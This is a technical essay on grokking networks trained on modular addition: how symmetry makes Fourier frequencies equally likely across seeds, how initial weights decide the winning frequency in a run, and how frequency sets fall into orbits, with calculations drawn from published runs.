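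Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, prove that training a two-layer network with squaring neurons on modular addition is equivariant. They extend the proof to Adam and weight decay, and note that little depends on the architecture. The theorem allows any permutation of the first input, the second input and the answers, including those that scramble the addition table. Training on a scrambled table produces a network scrambled in the same way. For frequencies, only the permutations that preserve the table matter, because the others change the task.

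Mohamadi and colleagues and Abbe and Boix-Adserà use equivariance to prove that some functions are hard to learn. An equivariant algorithm that learns one function must learn all its transformed versions equally well, and these may be too diverse for one method to learn. Early in training, a network behaves approximately like a kernel method, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between examples. Mohamadi and colleagues show that no equivariant kernel method can reach a low squared error on modular addition unless it trains on a constant fraction of all input pairs. This helps explain why networks memorise first and generalise late.

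For example, one transformer modulo 113 ended with frequencies 16, 30 and 56. Doubling these gives 32, 53 and 1, so under the four conditions that set was exactly as likely. Multiplying by the units gives 56 equally likely sets, and each frequency is in exactly three of them. The same reasoning applies to any other outcome, so the chance that a given frequency is a key frequency is the average number of key frequencies divided by (p − 1)/2. In the four runs by Chughtai and colleagues that average was 3.5, which would give each of the 56 frequencies a chance of 1 in 16.

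Every frequency is also equally likely to be the strongest or the first that the network learns. The argument doesn't determine how many frequencies a network learns, or the relative probability of two sets when no multiplication turns one into the other.

### Even over seeds, uneven in every run

Symmetry makes related frequencies equally likely across random seeds, but a single run keeps only a few frequencies. The initial weights happen to contain slightly more of some frequencies than others, and training amplifies these differences.

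Research on ensembles, which average the predictions of many networks, has made the same distinction. According to *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024), the average over infinitely wide networks is equivariant at every moment of training, although the individual members are not. The training data must include all transformed copies of each example. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) removes the assumption of infinite width. It requires a symmetric distribution of initial weights, and an architecture in which transforming the weights of any allowed network gives another allowed network. The distribution of trained weights is then also symmetric. The paper's simplest illustration uses reflection of a plane, where the equivariant networks are the points on the mirror line. Most members stay off the line throughout training, but each has an equally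 likely mirror image, so the average is symmetric.

The full addition table already contains all its transformed copies, so we can work out what the average network looks like. Take two-layer networks with separate weights for the two inputs, and let F(a, b, c) be the average logit over all seeds. Translations are task symmetries as well, so

F(a, b, c) = F(ua + s, ub + t, uc + s + t)

for every unit u and all s and t. Choosing s = −ua and t = −ub turns the right side into F(0, 0, u(c − a − b)). If c is the correct answer, this is F(0, 0, 0). If c is wrong and p is prime, some u makes u(c − a − b) equal to 1, so the value is F(0, 0, 1). The average logit therefore takes only two values, one for every correct answer and one for every wrong answer.

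The average over seeds contains all the frequencies in equal strength, even if no single network has more than one or two of them, so a single network looks very different from the average. In the example with p = 7, frequency 1 alone gave the wrong candidates scores from −0.90 to 0.62. If we add frequencies 1, 2 and 3 with equal weights, every wrong candidate scores −0.5 and the correct one scores 3.

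### Fixed and redrawn training sets

Many experiments train on part of the table. If all runs share one training set S and the seed changes only the initial weights, each run's counterpart is a run on S′, which the experiment doesn't include. Symmetry then guarantees only that K is as likely on S as uK is on S′. A particular training set may make certain frequencies more likely because of which pairs are missing.

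The effect is probably small when few pairs are missing. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, estimate how far the gradient early in training departs from its form on the full table. The average departure over all training sets is zero, so no frequency gains overall. For a single training set it generally isn't zero, and their bound on its variance is proportional to

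((1 − ρ) + α) / (ρp³),

where ρ is the fraction of pairs in the training set and α is the fraction of training examples with random labels. With clean labels, this is zero on the full table, and it is about nine times as large with 30% of the pairs as with 80%. In their experiments, which train on 80% of the pairs, the formula for the full table had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the actual gradient (1 would mean the same direction). But these results are about gradients. A small push early in training could still decide between two frequencies that are nearly level.

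One could measure the effect by using separate seeds for the split and the model:

- With one split and many model seeds, a histogram of key frequencies would reveal whether that split has favourites. If it does, other splits should have other favourites, and pooling enough of them should flatten the histogram.
- With one set of initial weights and many splits, key frequencies that mostly stay the same would indicate that the weights decide, not the data.
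- The histogram for S′ should be the histogram for S with each bar moved from k to uk. There is a version of this test for a single run: retrain from θ′ on S′, with the batches relabelled too, and the result should be uK, apart from the effects of numerical rounding.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* used the same data split across runs on arithmetic modulo 31 and found a correlation of 0.446 between the runs' logits. This doesn't settle whether the split made some frequencies more likely than others, because random sets of six or seven equally strong frequencies, out of the 15 available, would overlap enough to give about the same correlation.

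When McCracken and colleagues compare learning rates and weight decays, they draw new initial weights and a new split for every seed, as the argument requires.

### Counts from trained networks

The most direct test is to train many networks modulo a prime and count their frequencies. McCracken and colleagues did this modulo 59, with 500 seeds for each architecture (two kinds of transformer, and networks without attention). They publish the histograms but don't describe their shape, test whether they are uniform, or specify whether the train-test split changed with the seed. Even with 500 runs, a 10% preference for one frequency would be hard to detect. If each network learns about four of the 29 frequencies and all are equally likely, each frequency should appear in about 69 runs, give or take 8 by chance.

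Their count modulo 89 is much larger. Over 100,000 seeds, each of the 44 frequencies turned up about 10,000 times, and they call the distribution uniform. One chance in ten for each of 44 frequencies means 4.4 frequencies per network, which fits the roughly 4.5 groups of neurons that they report. Chance would move each count by only about 1%, so a preference of 5% ought to be visible. They describe their counting method as approximate, however, because one group of neurons can leave traces of its frequency in another. (They found an equally flat histogram for the composite modulus 91, which symmetry alone doesn't explain.)

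In the experiments modulo 89, about a quarter of the runs contain neurons that combine several frequencies, and 23 and 43 are the least common frequencies among these neurons. This can happen by chance even though symmetry rules out special frequencies when the modulus is prime, because some frequency has to be the least common. The two frequencies are also related. Doubling 23 gives 46, which is equivalent to 43 because 46 + 43 = 89. These neurons combine multiples of a base frequency, so the counts for 23 and 43 probably rise and fall together. Only a gap well beyond chance would mean that one of the four conditions had failed, for instance because all the runs used the same train-test split.

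Symmetry makes the frequencies equally likely across seeds, but it doesn't require the neurons within one network to be spread evenly across them. In the network that He and colleagues trained modulo 23, the 512 neurons together covered all 11 frequencies. That experiment meets the four conditions, since it used one-hot inputs, random initial weights, a version of Adam and the full table. But the symmetry would still hold if all 512 neurons shared one frequency, as long as that frequency was equally likely to be any of the 11 across seeds.

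The two kinds of evenness occur together if the neurons develop independently. Each neuron is then like a small run with a uniformly random frequency, so each of the 11 frequencies gets about 47 of the 512 neurons. The nearly even spread in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* is much stronger evidence of independence than the presence of all 11 frequencies, because a frequency with only a tenth of its fair share would still appear in about 99% of networks. In the networks modulo 89, the neurons can't have settled on frequencies independently, because even 128 independent neurons would have covered nearly all 44 frequencies, and these networks used only four or five.

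### Encodings that favour some frequencies

The input encoding can break the symmetry before training begins. Suppose that the network receives each number as a fixed vector made of waves, with power Pₖ at frequency k. The inner product of the vectors for a and b is then

Σₖ Pₖ cos(2πk(a − b)/p).

One-hot vectors have equal power at every frequency, and any two distinct ones have inner product 0. In an encoding with unequal powers, some pairs of numbers lie closer together than others. Multiplying the numbers by u then moves the power Pₖ from frequency k to uk, which changes the network's inputs in a way that reordering its weights can't undo.

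*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case for two-layer networks that start from very small weights. The loss of such a network stays level for long periods and then drops suddenly. While it is level, the inactive neurons slowly turn towards whatever correlates best with the remaining error, until one of them grows and adds a new feature. On modular addition, the network learns frequencies in decreasing order of their strength in the encoding. In an example with p = 20, the encoding has power at frequencies 1, 3 and 5, and the network learns them from strongest to weakest. With one-hot inputs all frequencies are equally strong, so the random initial weights have to determine which ones the network learns first.

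The symmetry argument still holds for random encodings if every seed draws new, independent vectors for the tokens, because no token is then special on average. If all seeds share the same random vectors, those vectors can make certain frequencies more likely in every run, just as a shared training set can.

### Number tokens in language models

Language models provide the strongest contrast because their training data isn't symmetric. They too give each token its own randomly initialized embedding, and the usual optimizers treat all tokens alike. Exchanging the tokens 7 and 8 throughout the training text would therefore produce the same models with the same probabilities, except with the two embeddings exchanged. But numbers in ordinary text are written in base ten, some appear far more often than others, and multiplying them all by 3 would change the text.

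*Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares number embeddings from transformer language models, other language models, and classical word embeddings. All of them have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, so parts of the embedding repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues had already found these periods in many transformer models. All three periods divide ten, so they correspond to whether the last digit is even, its remainder after division by 5, and the digit itself.

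The spikes also persist after large changes to the training data. *Convergent Evolution* describes experiments that progressively removed the co-occurrence of numbers with text, removed the interaction between numbers, or shortened the context. Each change made probes (simple models used to read information from the embeddings) less successful, but the spikes remained in every condition. All these changes can preserve how often each number occurs, so the unequal counts are a plausible cause of the spikes.

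Very different language models learn the same periods because decimal text distinguishes periods 2, 5 and 10 from the rest. But all frequencies are equivalent in the addition table modulo a prime, so transformers that differ only in their seed learn different frequencies for addition modulo 113.

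## What decides the frequency in a single run

Over many seeds, every frequency modulo a prime has the same chance of becoming a key frequency. In a single run, the seed fixes the initial weights, the training pairs and the order of the batches, so gradient descent can lead to only one outcome. Theory now explains which property of the starting point determines that outcome for a single neuron, and earlier experiments found a similar pattern in whole networks.

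### How one frequency takes over a neuron

Take a two-layer network with squaring neurons, in which each neuron applies the same weights θ to both inputs and has output weights ξ. At the start, θ and ξ are lists of p random numbers. Any such list is a constant plus a sum of waves:

θ(x) = constant + Σₖ αₖ cos(2πkx/p + φₖ)

ξ(x) = constant + Σₖ βₖ cos(2πkx/p + ψₖ).

An untrained neuron therefore contains all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, each with two magnitudes and two phases. A trained neuron has only one frequency, and its output phase is twice its input phase. He et al. measure how far each frequency is from that relation with the mismatch Dₖ = 2φₖ − ψₖ, taken the short way round the circle so that it lies between 0° and 180°.

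While all the weights are small, the network gives every candidate a probability close to 1/p, and gradient descent raises the correct logit relative to the average one. Over the whole addition table, a neuron's contribution to that difference is proportional to

Σₖ αₖ²βₖ cos Dₖ.

Squaring the input produces a wave of strength αₖ² and phase 2φₖ. The output weights pass this wave on with strength βₖ, and it helps the correct answer if the phases roughly agree and hurts it if they are opposed. Products of waves with different frequencies cancel over the full table, so each term contains only one frequency. Climbing this sum changes the magnitudes and the mismatch of each frequency as follows (leaving out the index k):

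dα/dt = 2p · αβ cos D

dβ/dt = p · α² cos D

dD/dt = −p · (4β + α²/β) sin D.

The third equation moves the mismatch towards zero unless it starts at exactly 180°. The first two make the magnitudes grow when the mismatch is below 90° and shrink when it is above. A frequency whose mismatch starts above 90° therefore weakens at first, and can grow only after its phases have shifted enough to bring the mismatch below 90°.

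Alignment happens early. The product α²β sin D stays constant under the equations, so the mismatch D has to fall as the magnitudes α and β rise. If a frequency starts with α = β and a mismatch of 60°, the mismatch is below 4° by the time β has doubled.

Once the phases are aligned and α = √2·β, the second equation becomes dβ/dt = 2pβ², so a frequency that is twice as strong grows four times as fast. If one frequency starts 10% stronger than another, it is 11 times as strong by the time it has grown a hundredfold, because the other has grown only tenfold. Under exponential growth at a common rate, the lead would stay at 10%.

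He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, after the hypothesis that a large network contains, before training, small subnetworks that could learn the task alone. Each frequency's ticket consists of its initial magnitudes and its initial mismatch. The winning frequency outgrows the rest, and weight decay, if used, later removes what remains of them. In their more informal web account, He and colleagues describe the winner as suppressing its competitors, but the equations contain no term through which one frequency slows another.

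They also track all 11 frequencies inside one neuron of a network trained modulo 23. Frequency 7 starts with the smallest mismatch, and its output magnitude rises clearly above the others after about 1,000 steps. Other runs vary the starting magnitude and mismatch of a frequency. The final magnitude is largest when the starting magnitude is large and the mismatch is small, while a frequency whose mismatch starts close to 180° stays negligible whatever its starting magnitude.

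When a network trains on only part of the table, waves of different frequencies no longer cancel exactly, so they affect each other. He and colleagues trained a network on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay. When it had memorised its training pairs, at about step 2,200, each neuron already had a dominant frequency, with noise at the others. Weight decay then removed the noise while accuracy on the unseen pairs rose.

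### Two theorems about the winner

When all frequencies start equally strong, the one with the smallest initial mismatch comes to dominate, according to Corollary 6.1 of He and colleagues. The corollary assumes squaring neurons, the full table, very small initial weights, and gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps). It also assumes that every frequency has the same initial magnitude κ in both layers and that all phases are independent and uniformly random. For any fixed ε, the output magnitudes of all the other frequencies drop below a fraction ε of the dominant one's within a time of order log p/(pκ). The probability that this fails shrinks roughly like a power of 1/p.

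The proof shows that if one frequency has a smaller mismatch than another and is at least as strong, the other can never overtake it. The first frequency grows faster, and its extra strength speeds up its alignment.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* treats the opposite case, in which the phases already agree and the magnitudes differ. Its Theorem 5.3 applies to commutative groups in which no non-trivial irrep is its own complex conjugate, which for cyclic groups means that n is odd. The network again has squaring neurons and shared input weights, starts with small logits and trains on the full table. The theorem also assumes that the input and output magnitudes start out equal at each frequency and that all phase mismatches start at zero. Under these conditions, the frequency with the largest initial magnitude comes to dominate, and it does so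 sooner when its initial lead is larger.

In this second model, the losing frequencies do shrink. Training keeps the total length of each neuron's input weights fixed, and also that of its output weights, so one frequency can grow only if others shrink. The paper's equations imply that a frequency grows only while its magnitude is above a weighted average of all the magnitudes, with stronger frequencies counting for more. As the strongest frequencies grow, they raise this average, and more of the others fall below it.

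Neither theorem covers standard random weights, because both magnitudes and mismatches vary. With independent Gaussian weights, the magnitudes in each layer have a standard deviation of about half their mean, while the mismatches of the leading frequencies become nearly equal as p grows. With 11 frequencies, the two smallest mismatches average 15° and 30°, but with the 56 frequencies modulo 113 they average about 3° and 6°, a difference that has almost no effect on the initial growth rate. So for large p, the initial magnitudes probably matter more than Corollary 6.1 alone suggests. The equations still determine which frequency wins when both vary, but no simple rule predicts it.

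### Survival in whole networks

Two years before these theorems, Ding, Guo and colleagues looked for the same kind of cause by experiment in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024). They trained networks to add modulo 59, using 80% of the pairs and weight decay. Each number has a learned embedding of 128 coordinates, and the two embeddings feed into two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Usually three to five of the 29 frequencies in the initial embedding survived, while the others decayed to almost nothing.

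A frequency's strength was measured by the squared size of its component in the embedding. High initial strength did not guarantee that a frequency would survive training. The experiment used 10 random embeddings, with 50 networks trained from each. Those 50 networks started with the same embedding, which training could then change, but the other weights and the training pairs were redrawn for each network. Across these runs, the correlation between a frequency's initial strength and the share of runs in which it survived was 0.85.

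The correlation between a frequency's initial strength and its survival could have some other cause, so they also changed the strength directly. They decomposed an initial embedding into its frequencies, enlarged or shrank one, reassembled the embedding and trained from there. The frequency survived nearly every time when it was much stronger than the rest, and rarely when it was much weaker. This is good evidence that initial strength helps cause survival.

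Frequencies whose strength grew most, or shrank least, over the first few steps were also more likely to survive. Given both initial strength and early growth, a linear classifier separated surviving frequencies from dead ones with 83.8% accuracy. This is weak evidence, because if only three to five of 29 frequencies survive, always guessing "dead" is right 83% to 90% of the time. The classifier may have learned little unless Ding and colleagues balanced the two classes, and they don't mention doing so. The experiments in which they changed the strength directly are much more convincing.

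The later theory supports both of their findings for single neurons. Theorem 5.3 proves that initial magnitude determines which frequency wins when the phases agree. The early growth they measured corresponds naturally to cos D, which sets the initial growth rate when magnitudes are equal. The theory may also explain why the embedding alone gave only probabilities, because the mismatch also depends on the output weights, which Ding and colleagues redrew in every run.

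But the theory doesn't explain why a whole network drops most frequencies, since independent neurons would together keep nearly all of them. In the experiments modulo 59, the number of surviving frequencies rose with the size of the embedding and fell as weight decay increased. Without weight decay, all of them survived and the network failed to generalise. Which frequencies survive therefore seems to depend on a limited resource that the whole network shares, which the equations for one neuron leave out.

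Ding and colleagues removed every frequency from an initial embedding except the one that had ended up strongest in an earlier run. Other frequencies reappeared during training, and the network finished with four. In the equations above, a frequency with α = 0 stays at zero, so something else in these networks, such as the extra hidden layer or the missing training pairs, must transfer strength between frequencies. When Ding and colleagues instead kept the two frequencies that had ended up strongest, the network used only those two and reached a very low loss. When it started with two frequencies chosen at random, it ended with at least three.

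### Why the two explanations don't compete

Initial weights and symmetry explain different things. Frequency 7 took over that neuron modulo 23 because it started with the smallest mismatch. By symmetry, random initial weights are as likely to favour any other frequency, so 7 isn't the one that usually takes over across thousands of neurons and seeds. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* connects the two explanations through the exchangeability of the initial magnitudes. Swapping these magnitudes between frequencies leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so each frequency is equally likely to have the largest.

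Each explanation can also hold without the other. Suppose we strengthened frequency 7 in the initial weights of every run. It would then win more often than the others through the lottery mechanism, but the odds would no longer be even, because the initial weights would no longer be symmetric across tokens. The interventions by Ding and colleagues break this symmetry on purpose, so they are not evidence against the symmetry argument. Now suppose the order of the training batches decided the frequency and the initial weights had no effect. The lottery mechanism would be wrong, but the odds would still be even as long as the batches were random.

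Symmetry limits which causal explanations are possible. If a rule predicts the winning frequency from the initial weights, relabelling the weights must relabel the prediction in the same way. "The smallest mismatch wins" meets this requirement because it refers to no particular frequency, but "the lowest frequency wins unless another is twice as strong" does not. The growth equations also meet it, since their coefficients contain p but not k.

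### Moving the winner by reordering the weights

This requirement can be tested on a single run by taking the neuron modulo 23 in which frequency 7 won and replacing θ(x) by θ(2x) and ξ(x) by ξ(2x) before training. In both layers, this moves the magnitude and phase of frequency k to frequency 2k. The smallest mismatch therefore moves from frequency 7 to 14, which is equivalent to 23 − 14 = 9. Rewriting 14 as 9 reverses the sign of both phases but doesn't change the size of the mismatch. The theory predicts that frequency 9 will win by the same margin and after the same number of steps.

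In a whole network, one could reorder the token rows of the embedding and the output weights by x → ux, for any unit u, and relabel the training pairs and batches to match. Every key frequency k should then move to uk, and the two runs should have the same loss curves. Rounding errors could change which of two nearly equal frequencies the network learns, but high-precision arithmetic would reduce that risk. As a control, one could shuffle the token rows randomly without changing the addition table. This spreads each frequency's component over all the others, so the new key frequencies should be unrelated to the old ones.

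The prediction is the same for ReLU neurons, although each neuron also picks up faint extra frequencies. He et al. found that a neuron that starts with only frequency k develops small components at multiples such as 3k and 5k. After relabelling, these should appear at 3uk and 5uk, which are still three and five times the main frequency, uk.

The full version of the test follows from algebra, so a clear failure would most likely come from an error in the code or a hidden asymmetry, such as a training split that was not relabelled. We would learn more from a partial version that reorders only the embedding and leaves the output weights and training pairs unchanged. The embedding strength at each frequency k then moves to uk, where it is paired with new output phases. If the key frequencies still tend to move to uk, embedding strength is the main factor in which frequencies the network learns.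 If they move to unrelated frequencies instead, the match between the layers matters more.

Another version of this test could use the set-up of Ding and colleagues, who keep the embedding fixed and redraw everything else in each run. Reordering only the embedding should move the survival rate of each frequency k to frequency uk. With 50 runs per embedding, each measured rate has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to recognise the pattern when some frequencies nearly always survive and others almost never do.

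Neither Ding and colleagues nor the two 2026 papers report a run with reordered tokens. The closest experiment changes the strength of one frequency by hand. Its result agrees with the prediction, but it tests only whether strength matters, not whether an advantage has exactly the same effect at frequency uk as it had at k.

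## Sets of frequencies that no relabelling can equate

Modulo a prime, relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other. But a network uses several frequencies at once, and a relabelling multiplies all of them by the same unit. If one frequency is three times another, it stays so under every relabelling. Two networks whose frequencies have different ratios have therefore learned different solutions, which no relabelling can make the same.

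### Two kinds of pair modulo 11

With p = 11 there are five frequencies, counting k and 11 − k as the same, and ten ways to choose two of them. Every relabelling rotates the ring formed by repeated doubling, 1 → 2 → 4 → 3 → 5 → 1, so neighbours on the ring stay neighbours. The five pairs of neighbours form one orbit: {1,2}, {2,4}, {3,4}, {3,5} and {1,5}. The other five pairs form a second orbit: {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3}, {2,5} and {4,5}. One frequency is double the other in the first orbit and triple the other in the second.

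These two orbits are not equally good at addition. Suppose that both frequencies have weight 1, and let d be the distance from a candidate to the correct answer. The scores are then:

| Pair | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 2.00 | 1.26 | −0.24 | −1.10 | −0.80 | −0.12 |
| {1,3} | 2.00 | 0.70 | −0.54 | 0.27 | 0.19 | −1.61 |

The margin, the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong score, is 0.74 for {1,2} and 1.30 for {1,3}. The first pair does worse because frequencies 1 and 2 both give a fairly high score to the candidate next to the correct answer. If the weights can be unequal but must still add up to 2, the best choice for each pair raises the margins to 1.01 and 1.50, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

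Every pair in an orbit has the same margin, and the same holds for larger sets. For a set K with weights αₖ, the margin is the smallest value of

Σₖ αₖ(1 − cos(2πkd/p))

over all d from 1 to p − 1. Multiply every frequency by a unit u and let the weights travel with them. The sum for d now equals the old sum for ud. As d runs through the numbers from 1 to p − 1, so does ud, in a different order. The new set therefore produces the same list of values, and the smallest one is unchanged.

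Symmetry only rules out preferences within an orbit, so training may still favour one orbit over another.

Accuracy alone does not favour one orbit over another. Wang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network can use any non-zero frequencies, one per neuron. If the phases are random and each neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases, the probability that the network adds correctly tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. This holds even if all the neurons share one frequency. So every orbit contains working solutions for a wide enough network, and the orbits differ only in the margin between correct and incorrect answers.

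The differences are much bigger for larger primes. Modulo 59, the frequencies {1,2} have a margin of 0.03 when equally weighted, and {1,9} have a margin of 0.34. This may help explain a result of Ding and colleagues, whose networks succeeded with the two frequencies that had ended strongest in an earlier run, but not with two chosen at random. The successful pair may have had a good ratio, a strong start in the initial weights, or both, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Trying other pairs with the same ratio, all set to the same initial strength, could do so. If the ratio matters most, nearly all of them should work.

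### Counting the orbits modulo 113

Most of the published experiments use p = 113, which has 56 frequencies. We can again arrange them on a ring, now by repeated tripling: 1, 3, 9, 27, 32 (because 81 counts as 32), and so on through 56 positions. Multiplying by any unit turns the ring by some number of steps, and multiplying by 3 turns it by one.

A set of key frequencies is then a pattern of black beads on a ring of otherwise white ones, and an orbit consists of all the rotations of one pattern. Mathematicians call such an orbit a necklace. Turning the ring over doesn't count as a relabelling, because it would replace each frequency by its inverse modulo 113, which does not preserve addition.

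There are 27,720 ways to choose three frequencies from 56. No rotation except the full turn leaves such a pattern unchanged, so every orbit has 56 members, and there are 27,720 / 56 = 495 orbits. With four frequencies a few patterns repeat after a half or a quarter turn, and their orbits are smaller. The standard counting formula (Burnside's lemma) averages, over all 56 rotations, the number of patterns that each one leaves unchanged:

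(367,290 + 378 + 2 × 14) / 56 = 6,566.

Here 367,290 is the number of sets of four frequencies, 378 is the number that a half turn leaves unchanged, and 14 is the number that each of the two quarter turns leaves unchanged. No turn short of a full one leaves a set of five frequencies unchanged, so the count for five is 3,819,816 / 56 = 68,211.

| Frequencies in the set | Sets | Orbits |
|---|---|---|
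| 1 | 56 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,540 | 28 |
| 3 | 27,720 | 495 |
| 4 | 367,290 | 6,566 |
| 5 | 3,819,816 | 68,211 |

With just three frequencies there are already hundreds of solutions that no relabelling connects.

### How many bits symmetry accounts for

Entropy lets us express this as a share. The entropy of a random choice, in bits, is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the outcome with efficient questioning. We can identify a network's set of frequencies by asking first which orbit the set belongs to and then which member of that orbit it is. The total entropy is the sum of the entropies of these two steps, and only the second comes from relabelling.

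The second part can't exceed log₂ 56 = 5.8 bits, because no orbit has more than 56 members. The first part depends on how often training ends in each orbit, which nobody has measured. If we assume that all sets of a given size are equally likely, the split is as follows:

| Frequencies in the set | Total entropy | Relabelling | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.8 bits | 5.8 bits | 39% |
| 4 | 18.5 bits | 5.8 bits | 31% |
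| 5 | 21.9 bits | 5.8 bits | 27% |

The share falls as sets get larger, because the total grows while the relabelling part stays the same.

The assumption that all sets are equally likely is probably false, but correcting it could only raise the percentages for sets of each size. When training is equivariant and every seed draws its own training pairs, all members of an orbit are equally likely, so the relabelling part stays at 5.8 bits even if some orbits are more likely than others. (The few small orbits among sets of four make a negligible difference.) Unequal likelihoods between orbits reduce only the first part. If training always ended in the single best orbit of triples, relabelling would account for all of the variation.

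There is some evidence of such preferences. McCracken and colleagues trained networks modulo 91 from 100,000 seeds and looked at which frequencies occur together. Networks that had frequency 2 were less likely to have 1 or 4, its half and its double. For frequency 7, they name 14 and 43 as the less common partners. The double of 7 is 14, but its half is 42, because 2 × 42 = 91 − 7, so the 43 may be a slip. They attribute the pattern to related frequencies raising the scores of the same wrong answers. The {1,2} orbit modulo 11 is a small example.

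Their other large experiment, with 100,000 seeds modulo 89, could show how unevenly training reaches the orbits. Modulo 89 there are 44 frequencies, and the sets of four form 3,091 orbits. If 40,000 of those networks had exactly four frequencies, each orbit would contain about 13 of them on average, enough to notice orbits that training reaches several times more often than others. Counting pairs of frequencies by their ratio would be far more precise, because there are only 22 kinds of pair.

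### The published runs belong to different orbits

The 2023 comparison of four transformers modulo 113 listed the key frequencies under their usual labels. We check below whether any two of those runs are the same up to relabelling. The papers don't make this comparison, so the results are new calculations from the published lists.

Runs 1 and 4 have three frequencies each, {16, 30, 56} and {11, 12, 18}. To compare them, divide each set by one of its members, which turns that member into 1. Since there are three members to choose from, each set has three such forms:

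| Set | Divided by its first member | By its second | By its third |
|---|---|---|---|
| {16, 30, 56} | {1, 16, 53} | {1, 7, 32} | {1, 32, 53} |
| {11, 12, 18} | {1, 40, 53} | {1, 48, 55} | {1, 32, 37} |

If a relabelling turned one run into the other, the two rows would contain the same forms. They have none in common, so the runs differ in more than labels.

Some of the forms share two frequencies, such as {1, 32, 53} and {1, 32, 37}. This is the same overlap we found earlier by multiplying run 1 by 36. It is weak evidence of similarity because we could pick the best of 56 relabellings, and with that freedom roughly three in ten pairs of random triples can be made to overlap as much.

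For larger sets, using the ring is quicker. A rotation doesn't change the gaps between the beads, so two sets belong to the same orbit exactly when they have the same gaps in the same circular order. The table gives the gaps for all the transformers modulo 113 with three or four key frequencies, from Chughtai and colleagues and from Nanda and colleagues. Each set is listed in ring order.

| Source | Key frequencies | Gaps |
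|---|---|---|
| Chughtai, run 1 | 30, 56, 16 | 4, 4, 48 |
| Chughtai, run 4 | 18, 11, 12 | 4, 7, 45 |
| Nanda | 40, 44, 53 | 35, 10, 11 |
| Chughtai, run 2 | 49, 52, 43, 53 | 30, 1, 5, 20 |
| Chughtai, run 3 | 33, 19, 56, 25 | 24, 1, 10, 21 |
| Nanda | 9, 2, 19, 31 | 10, 31, 7, 8 |
| Nanda | 49, 45, 52, 31 | 13, 17, 4, 22 |
| Nanda | 32, 17, 51, 42 | 1, 1, 15, 39 |

No two rows match, and the main network of Nanda and colleagues, with five frequencies, can't match any of them. So any two of the nine transformers learned solutions that differ by more than a relabelling.

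If the sets are random, a match would be surprising, since two random triples share an orbit only one time in 495. The comparison does rule out every run finding the same solution with the frequencies relabelled, but it doesn't rule out training favouring a small number of orbits. If each run's set of four came from one of just ten equally likely orbits, five runs would still all differ 30% of the time.

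If all frequencies have a weight of 1, the margins of the three triples are 0.64, 0.43 and 0.55, in the order of the table. Triples in the orbit of {1, 2, 3} have a margin of only 0.02, but a random triple typically has a margin of about 0.4, so three runs are no evidence that training selects for large margins. The margin also doesn't predict the test loss in this small sample, since run 4 has a smaller margin than run 1 but a slightly lower loss. Real networks weight their frequencies unequally, and a network can compensate for a small margin by scaling up all its logits.

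### Frequencies that come with their doubles

The simpler networks without attention, which Chughtai and colleagues also trained modulo 113, had 13, 11, 15 and 10 key frequencies. No two of these sets have the same size, so no relabelling can equate them. But in each network, many of the frequencies are doubles of others, a pattern that is hard to see from the usual labels. In the first run, for example, doubling 11 repeatedly gives 11 → 22 → 44 → 25 → 50 → 13, all of which are key frequencies (88 counts as 25, and 100 counts as 13).

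A random set of m frequencies out of 56 contains m(m − 1)/55 such pairs (k, 2k) on average. The actual numbers are much higher:

| Run | Key frequencies | Pairs (k, 2k) | Expected by chance | Pairs (k, 3k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 9 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 6 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 7 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Total | 49 | 27 | 10.3 | 9 |

The total of 27 is more than six standard deviations above the number expected by chance. Pairs (k, 3k) serve as a control because the number expected by chance is the same, and their total of 9 is not unusual.

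Symmetry permits this kind of regularity, because a pair (k, 2k) remains a pair of the same kind after any relabelling.

The order in which the networks learned their frequencies suggests that the excess of doubled pairs comes almost entirely from frequencies learned late. In run 2, the first six frequencies were 7, 22, 25, 24, 36 and 30, and the last five were 14, 41, 44, 48 and 50, which are the doubles of 7, 36, 22, 24 and 25. In one network trained modulo 118, the last six frequencies are the doubles of the first six. If we keep only the first six frequencies of each run modulo 113, 3 doubled pairs remain, against 2.2 expected by chance.

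These late frequencies may be by-products of the ReLU function. He and colleagues note that when the phases in a network are evenly spread, the linear part of ReLU cancels and each neuron acts like half an absolute value. A neuron of frequency k with phase φ receives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos θ, where θ = w(a + b)/2 + φ.

The absolute value of a cosine is itself a sum of waves:

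|cos θ| = 2/π + (4/π) · (cos 2θ/3 − cos 4θ/15 + cos 6θ/35 − …).

The term in 2θ contains w(a + b), the summed angle that the circuit needs. The term in 4θ contains 2w(a + b), the summed angle for frequency 2k, and is one fifth as strong as the 2θ term, with the opposite sign. The term in 6θ gives frequency 3k and is about 9% as strong as the 2θ term. Neurons of frequency k therefore already compute what a circuit of frequency 2k would need, and the output weights only have to use it.

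Early in training, a neuron's output weights contain the same waves as its average output, in the same proportions, because gradient descent first changes the weight for candidate c in proportion to the neuron's average output on pairs that sum to c, measured relative to its overall average. The neuron's contribution to the logits is its output multiplied by these weights, so frequency 2k appears with (1/5)² = 4% of the strength of frequency k, and frequency 3k with 0.7%. The minus signs cancel, so both contributions favour the correct answer.

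This fits the criterion Chughtai and colleagues used, which counted a frequency as key if its cosine had a correlation of more than 0.005 with the logits. In a network with six equally strong main frequencies, each has a correlation of about 0.41. The by-product at 2k then reaches 0.016, above the threshold, and the one at 3k reaches 0.003, below it. That would explain why the lists contain so many doubles but no surplus of triples.

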